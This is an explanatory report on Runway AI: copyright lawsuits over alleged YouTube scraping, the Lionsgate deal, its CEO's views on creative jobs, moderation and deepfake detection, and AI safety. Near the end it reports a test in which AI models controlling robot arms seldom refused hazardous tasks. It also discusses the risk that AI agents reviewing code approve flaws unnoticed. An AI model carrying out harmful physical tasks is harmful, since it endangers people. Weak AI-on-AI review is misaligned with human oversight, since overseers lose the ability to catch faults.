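Most of the legal argument is about what "access" means. Section 1201 bans people from bypassing access controls, which stop them getting to a work at all. For copy controls, which let people see a work but not copy it, the section bans supplying tools to defeat them but not using those tools, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains.

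Defendants say that YouTube controls only copying, not access, because anyone can watch most of its videos free. *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, a Chambers guide to these cases, quotes a 2017 California court decision that accepted a narrow reading of this kind. Creators reply that YouTube gives the public access to a stream but not to the file, and that the same measure can control both access and copying.

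Both readings are plausible. The defendants' seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "access", because somebody who has watched a whole video has surely had access to it. But the creators can fairly answer that the DMCA's test is whether a measure requires some process before the work can be reached, and the cipher does require one. Gardner's wording may not help him, because he writes that YouTube's users get a right "of access, not possession", which is close to what Runway would want to argue.

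#### How much is at stake?

The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Gardner's proposed class appears to include more than a million people. At one violation per member, damages for a million members would be $200 million to $2.5 billion. Runway has raised about $860 million in total.

That class size looks speculative, since 404 Media's list had thousands of channels, not a million. But Gardner wants to count every download separately. If Runway had taken 100 videos from each of 4,000 channels, for example, minimum damages would still be $80 million. Damages on this scale would give Runway a strong reason to settle if a court approved the class.

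### The YouTube cases in court

Ace Cam, the company behind the YouTube channel Random Golf Club, sued first, on February 18, 2026. Gardner followed five days later. Businessing LLC, YouTuber Ali Spagnola's company, sued on February 27.

Judge Lewis Kaplan of the Southern District of New York merged the Businessing and Ace Cam cases in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Consolidate Actions* (2026), filed on March 27. Under the order, later suits in his district over similar facts will join them unless someone objects. The order lists both cases as pending in the same district and gives them New York case numbers. This contradicts AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc*, which places Businessing's case in the Central District of California.

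Law360's *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc* (2026) lists Gardner's suit, the California case, in the Central District under Judge Dolly M. Gee. Besides the DMCA claim, the suit includes claims for unfair competition under California law and for unjust enrichment. ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicted that it would be folded into the New York proceedings, but it is unclear whether that has happened.

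Around early November 2026, a New York federal judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action over Runway's alleged scraping of YouTube, finding the copyright-law allegations sufficient for now, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The judge was almost certainly Kaplan, ruling in the merged Ace Cam and Businessing case, because he had arranged to receive all such suits in the district. Runway probably argued, as other defendants have, that YouTube's measures only control copying.

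The judge had to assume that the creators' account was true, so the ruling is not evidence that Runway scraped anything. But it allows the creators to seek Runway's download records and question its staff under oath. That could show what Runway trained Gen-3 on, although much of the material might stay confidential.

In 2026, judges also let YouTube scraping claims proceed against Snap (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026), Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026) and ByteDance. The judge in the ByteDance case found it plausible that the company had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). The closest comparison for Runway is the record companies' case against the AI music company Udio, because Hellerstein refused to dismiss their circumvention claim in the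 same New York court where Kaplan sits (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

In August, a judge in another music case, against Suno, reached a similar result. Suno had argued that YouTube's cipher only controls copying, but the judge allowed the record companies to add a section 1201 claim (*Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, 2026). But in July a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit against SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, though Google may file again (Techdirt, *dmca 1201*). Reddit's suit against SerpApi survived. The court there held that a measure can control access even when human users can see the same material freely (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026).

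The case most likely to settle the question for Runway's New York case is *Yout v. RIAA*, now before the Second Circuit. Yout, a service that downloads YouTube videos, is appealing a lower court's 2022 ruling against it. It argues that there is no barrier to bypass, because anyone with a web browser can reach the videos. The RIAA, which represents record companies, answers that permission to watch a stream does not include a right to download the file (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*).

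Judge Hellerstein asked the parties in the Udio case to tell him when the Second Circuit rules in Yout's case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026). The Second Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled yet. A win for Yout could end most of the New York case against Runway, whatever the download records contain. If Yout loses, the dispute will mainly be about what Runway did.

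### The licensed alternative

Runway has also obtained some training data by agreement. In September 2024, two months after the 404 Media report, it announced a deal with the film studio Lionsgate. Runway could train a custom model on the studio's library of more than 20,000 film and television titles, which Lionsgate and its filmmakers would use to plan and finish productions. As announced, the deal did not give Runway's other customers a model trained on that library.

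The results seem modest so far. A year later, TheWrap reported that the library was too small to support a useful model by itself. There were also doubts about whether Lionsgate could license everything in its films, since actors and others may have rights in their work or likenesses. Lionsgate said it was pleased with the partnership.

If each title averaged an hour, Lionsgate's library would yield about 14 million five-second clips, more than twice the number Runway used for Gen-1. That could still be too little, because Runway also trained Gen-1 on 240 million images, and customers now expect far more from a video model than they did in 2023. A custom model would probably have to start from one of Runway's general models and then train on the studio's films. Any legal problems with the general model would then apply to the custom model too, and Lionsgate's permission would cover only the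 last part of the training.

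## What have Runway's leaders said and done about creative work and AI safety?

Valenzuela has predicted since at least 2023 that AI will eliminate many creative jobs, and he thinks film will improve because far more people will be able to make films. Runway has detailed rules against deceptive and abusive video. In his long interviews, Valenzuela has only briefly discussed larger risks, such as people losing control of AI.

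### Valenzuela's predictions about creative jobs

In 2023, while Hollywood's actors were on strike partly over AI, Valenzuela told TIME that he expected AI to generate all the media and entertainment people consume. He accepted that many creative jobs would then disappear, comparing them to the theater orchestras that accompanied silent films until films had sound. But he hoped for stories from people who had never been able to afford filmmaking. During the strikes, he also told VentureBeat that he empathized with artists who felt threatened, but that the conversation about Hollywood and AI "needs to be more nuanced."

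A year later he sounded more reassuring. In Fortune's (2024) summary, he told a conference that July that artists should embrace AI as a tool and not fear that it would put them out of work. That is hard to reconcile with what he had told TIME, although the wording is Fortune's, not his.

Valenzuela again spoke frankly about job losses in June 2025, saying "Yes, we're going to lose some jobs" in The Verge's *Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela wants Hollywood to embrace AI video*. He argued that society should worry more about people than jobs and teach them to do something else. His examples of vanished jobs were elevator operators and the people who threw stones at windows to wake workers before alarm clocks existed. He also said that typing in a script would probably never produce the film its writer had in mind, because somebody still has to direct the software.

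By February 2026 Valenzuela was blunter, telling The Washington Post, whose profile appears in NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Cristóbal Valenzuela, CEO of Runway, Featured in Post Next 50* (2026), that "AI is basically eating Hollywood." He called AI a new medium that needs a new kind of artist, and compared it to photography, which was a new medium rather than a better kind of painting.

His forecast about jobs has changed little, though his message was softer in 2024. His expectations for Hollywood are less clear. In August 2025, according to The Ankler's *‘What’s Ethical AI?’*, he thought AI and traditional filmmaking would coexist and serve different audiences, as YouTube and streaming services do. That fits with AI "eating Hollywood" only if traditional film survives as a smaller business.

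### Is the comparison with sound film fair?

Valenzuela makes the history of sound film seem more comforting than it is. According to the American Federation of Musicians, their union, about 22,000 theater musicians lost their jobs within about three years of the first talkie, while soundtracks created only a few hundred jobs for musicians. Sound also made new careers possible, as Valenzuela says, but mostly for people other than those who had lost their work. His example, the film composer Hans Zimmer, was born in 1957, decades after the theater musicians lost their jobs.

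Retraining is supposed to close that gap. Runway gives film schools free access to its software, and NYU teaches a course on using it. *Hollywood studios hunt for AI-trained film graduates* (Popa, 2026) reports that studios now want film graduates who already use AI, and that Runway, Google and OpenAI are training them through courses and residencies. These programs help students, but they do much less for mid-career storyboard artists, the sort of people Valenzuela said the industry should retrain.

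Valenzuela has used storyboards as an example of what Runway can do. An artist usually spends a week or two drawing them for a few scenes, but he told The Verge that he had generated a set during a call with a studio while someone read him the script. He also said that Runway could help a studio make a film for a couple of million dollars instead of hundreds of millions, and charge for part of the saving. Much of the cost of a film is people's pay. If a $200 million film came to cost $2 million, studios would have to make 100 times as many films to spend the same amount, and audiences don't have time to watch that many.

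Cheaper effects can also create work that would not otherwise exist. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that the makers of the Argentine series *The Eternaut* had used generative AI for a shot of a collapsing building. He said that they finished it ten times faster than they could have with ordinary effects tools, and that the shot would otherwise have been too expensive for the series. AI may not have taken anyone's job in that case, but on a film with the budget for ordinary effects, the same saving probably means fewer hours for effects artists.

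Employment figures are a poor way to settle the argument because the film business has had other troubles. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC, collapsed in February 2025. Its chief executive blamed a slow recovery from the pandemic, a costly corporate separation and the writers' strike, not AI.

The elevator comparison also leaves out much of what the unions want. They were bargaining over who controls the technology and who gets paid, and neither got or needed a ban on it. In their 2023 contracts, the actors' union won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas of performers, and the writers' union won a rule that studios cannot require writers to use AI.

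Unlike the elevator operators, artists can also complain that companies used their work to build their replacement. The Verge's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, asked Valenzuela twice whether Runway had trained on YouTube videos, the issue at the center of several lawsuits against the company. Valenzuela said only that Runway used a variety of datasets and would probably never disclose its methods. He argued that models are like students, learning patterns instead of storing what they see. That argument may help Runway in court, but it doesn't answer people who object to their work being used without permission.

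Patel also suggested that creative workers increasingly use AI while disliking it. Valenzuela said he rarely saw this. He described a television producer who called himself "very anti-AI" but changed his mind after a 25-minute demonstration, and effects artists who work weekends because directors make late changes and who welcome anything faster. Both stories are believable, but an artist can use a tool because competitors do and still think it is bad for the profession. Studios could also respond to faster software by hiring fewer effects artists instead of giving them their weekends back.

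### Does cheaper software let new people in?

Valenzuela's argument about access is better than his argument about jobs. He told The Verge that he once could not afford Adobe's software and did not own a camera until he was 27. Runway has a free tier, and even its most expensive individual plan costs far less than a film crew.

His favorite evidence is *Flow*, which won the 2025 Academy Award for animated feature on a budget he put at under $10 million, against competitors costing $100 million or more. *Flow* shows that a small team with good software can beat a big studio. But its makers animated it in Blender, a free 3D program, rather than with generative AI, so cheap tools were already helping new filmmakers enter the field.

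He also expects ideas to matter more than money or connections once anyone can make a film that looks expensive. This seems doubtful, because billions of people can already publish video and most of them struggle to find viewers. If good-looking films become plentiful, marketing and connections could matter more.

Submissions to Runway's AI Film Festival grew from 300 in its first year to 6,000 in 2025, its third, when Runway held it at Lincoln Center in New York. Runway works on the festival with the Tribeca festival and American Cinema Editors, an editors' society, and has since added IMAX as a partner. The twentyfold increase is good evidence that many people want to make films with AI. It does not show how many of them were previously shut out of filmmaking, since a working director can enter as easily as a beginner. The festival screened ten finalists in 2025, or about one in every 600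 submissions.

The Hundred Film Fund, which Runway announced in September 2024, addresses money more directly. It began with $5 million for up to 100 films that use AI, an average of $50,000 each if Runway funds all 100. That could pay for a short film or part of a feature. To judge whether the fund widens access, one would need to know who received the grants, whether they had made films before and whether they found an audience. Both projects are also partly marketing, because they advertise Runway's products.

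### Deception and misuse

Runway's (2026) usage policy bans using anyone's image, video or audio without permission, impersonating people, and deliberately misleading others. It also bans sexual deepfakes, graphic violence, and attempts to imitate the style of a known, living artist. Runway's talking characters must not act as therapists or have the face or voice of anyone under 18. Runway indefinitely suspends accounts involved with child sexual abuse material and reports the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works with police.

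The rule about artists' styles goes beyond what copyright law requires, but it is in tension with Runway's silence about its training data. The company will not say whether it got permission from the people in its training videos, though it requires users to get permission before using a person's image.

To enforce the rules, Runway filters training data, trains models to avoid some harmful content, and has testers try to misuse them before launch. Software then checks what users enter and what the model produces, and staff review complaints and appeals, according to Runway's *Building new worlds responsibly*. Users who repeatedly set off the filters lose their accounts automatically.

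The most detailed figures on Runway's visual moderation system are two years old. Ghadiyaram (2024) reported in *Foundations for Safe Generative Media* that the system caught 88% of harmful material in a test, against 79% for the best outside system. It wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless material, half the other system's rate. Together with the 88% catch rate, its F1 score of 83% (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) implies that roughly four in five of its flags were correct. Both the models and the moderation have changed since.

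Ghadiyaram describes safeguards that stop users from depicting "known personalities". Misuse of a person's likeness is harder to police than gore, because a filter can learn to recognize a film star but not most private individuals, and it cannot detect whether they agreed to appear. Protecting an ex-partner or a classmate therefore depends largely on the user's honesty and on somebody reporting the video afterwards.

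#### Can viewers tell?

In January 2026 Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a test of whether people could tell its generated videos from real ones. Each of 1,043 people watched ten real clips and ten made with Gen-4.5, all five seconds long. For each generated clip, Runway gave the model the first frame of a real stock video and used its first output. Viewers were right 57.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did best with faces, hands and human actions, at 58–65%, and worse than chance with animals and architecture.

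Runway counted fewer than 10% of people as able to tell the clips apart. These were the 99 people who got at least 15 of the 20 right. If everyone had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 83 people would have reached 15 by luck, so there is little evidence of a small group with a better eye. Almost everyone seems to have done slightly better than chance.

The test was harder than real life because each fake began with a genuine frame, but it was also easier because participants knew to look for fakes, and people scrolling through social media usually don't. Valenzuela said in June 2026 that most social media users had watched AI-generated video without knowing it, which is quite plausible given these results.

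Runway concluded that spotting fakes by eye is not a good enough basis for trust. Its main alternative is content provenance, information attached to a file about how it was made. Runway adds this to all its output using C2PA, an industry standard, but acknowledges that the standard "is not infallible." The information can disappear when someone records the screen or a website re-encodes the video, so a missing label doesn't show that a video is real.

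C2PA is the only provenance measure on Runway's safety page. OpenAI used more measures for Sora before closing the product in April 2026. Every Sora video had visible and invisible marks, and OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Visible marks can annoy paying filmmakers, so Runway has a commercial reason to avoid them, but a tracing tool would not have that drawback.

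### Who should be responsible?

Valenzuela puts most of the responsibility for making AI safe on society. Asked about deepfakes and scams in Masters of Scale's *Hollywood’s hottest AI partner*, a 2025 interview, he compared AI to cars, which people made safer with seat belts, licenses and social norms. He said this was not the job of one company or person. He made a similar point to The Verge, saying that when people used cameras to bootleg films in theaters, society banned the recording rather than the cameras.

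The car comparison partly undermines his argument. Drivers need licenses, but US law has also required manufacturers to install seat belts since 1968. By the same reasoning, governments could require AI companies to build in provenance marks or test their models before release.

His position on regulation is unclear. He told The Verge that powerful AI should have "systems of regulation and safety on top," but two months later he told The Ankler that regulation would "stifle" innovation. The statements are consistent if he favors rules about how people use AI and opposes rules about how companies build it, as the camera example also suggests. But he hasn't clearly made that distinction in these interviews.

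He has been more specific about disclosure, though still vague. He told Masters of Scale that somebody who pretends to be real on a video call should disclose that they are AI-generated. He thought disclosure mattered less for stories and teaching, and he expected people to adjust, as audiences did after early films of moving trains supposedly frightened them. His interviewer, Bob Safian, objected that people in a theater know they are watching a film. Safian was right, because a fake news clip works only if the viewer doesn't know it is fake.

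### World models, robots and loss of control

Neither The Verge nor Masters of Scale asked Valenzuela directly whether people could lose control of advanced AI. He came closest to the subject when Safian mentioned dystopian predictions. Valenzuela replied that people associate AI with science fiction such as *Terminator*, called himself an optimist, and said that society could prevent misuse. His reply addressed public attitudes more than whether the risk is real. ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* reports that he also said he wanted to ensure that AI "is not monopolized by two or three companies." Runway competes with those companies, so this statement also promotes its business.

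Germanidis leads the research on world models, which makes the question more pressing because these models can help train machines that act in the physical world. He discussed a commercial risk with JDN in August 2026, so his answer doesn't show what he thinks about loss of control.

In November, Runway released Praxis-1, a robot-control model. The release announcement covers the model's performance, how to adapt it and why the weights are open, but includes no risk assessment. One may exist in the technical documentation or in material for partners. Three robotics companies had already run the model on their own machines, including a humanoid and a warehouse robot. That is useful practical testing, but it is not the same as checking how the model responds to a dangerous instruction.

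Such a check would be worthwhile. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a September test in which the group Robocurve put three AI models in charge of real robot arms and gave them five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Praxis-1 was not among the three, so the result shows only that robot builders shouldn't count on refusals. Physical limits on force, speed and reach are safer.

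Open weights make this more important. Runway can suspend an abusive user of its video service, but it cannot suspend someone running Praxis-1 on their own computer. Users may also be able to remove any safety training, because the release includes code for retraining the model. However, open weights let outside researchers look for dangerous behavior without Runway's permission. The tradeoff is probably reasonable for a model that still fails more than half the tasks on its main benchmark, but it would be less so for a much more capable successor.

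### AI agents that approve code

Runway has also started letting AI agents approve changes to its own software. Programmers normally submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague checks before it joins the main code. In *Building a Software Factory* (Alvarez, 2026), a Runway engineer explains that agents were writing changes faster than people could review them. Agents drove 38% of the pull requests Runway merged in October 2026, up from 0.1% in June.

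One AI agent now reviews each code change and another rates its risk as low, medium or high, choosing the higher rating when unsure. AI can approve low-risk changes alone, and medium-risk ones where the team responsible for that code allows it. A person has to approve high-risk changes and anything that affects databases, passwords and other secrets, login systems or the way Runway deploys software.

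At first, Runway's AI reviewer approved code changes alongside people. From mid-October, its approval alone was enough. Across September and October, people objected to 15 of the 977 changes it approved (1.5%). The typical wait for a first approval fell from over two hours to about five minutes. In Runway's core API repository, about seven in ten of the merges the AI reviewed went through on its approval alone. Engineers later reversed about one in a thousand of the changes merged this way.

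This is a sensible way to hand over a job gradually, and Alvarez says the team decided how to judge each step before seeing the results. But the figures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Objections may be low partly because people who trust the reviewer have stopped reading closely. Runway reports that engineers reversed AI-approved changes no more often than human-approved ones, but people handle the riskiest changes, so the AI's record ought to be better. Engineers also mostly reverse changes with faults that somebody notices quickly. A subtle security flaw could stay in the code for months, and the agent that wrote the code and the agent that approved it might have missed the flaw for the same reason.
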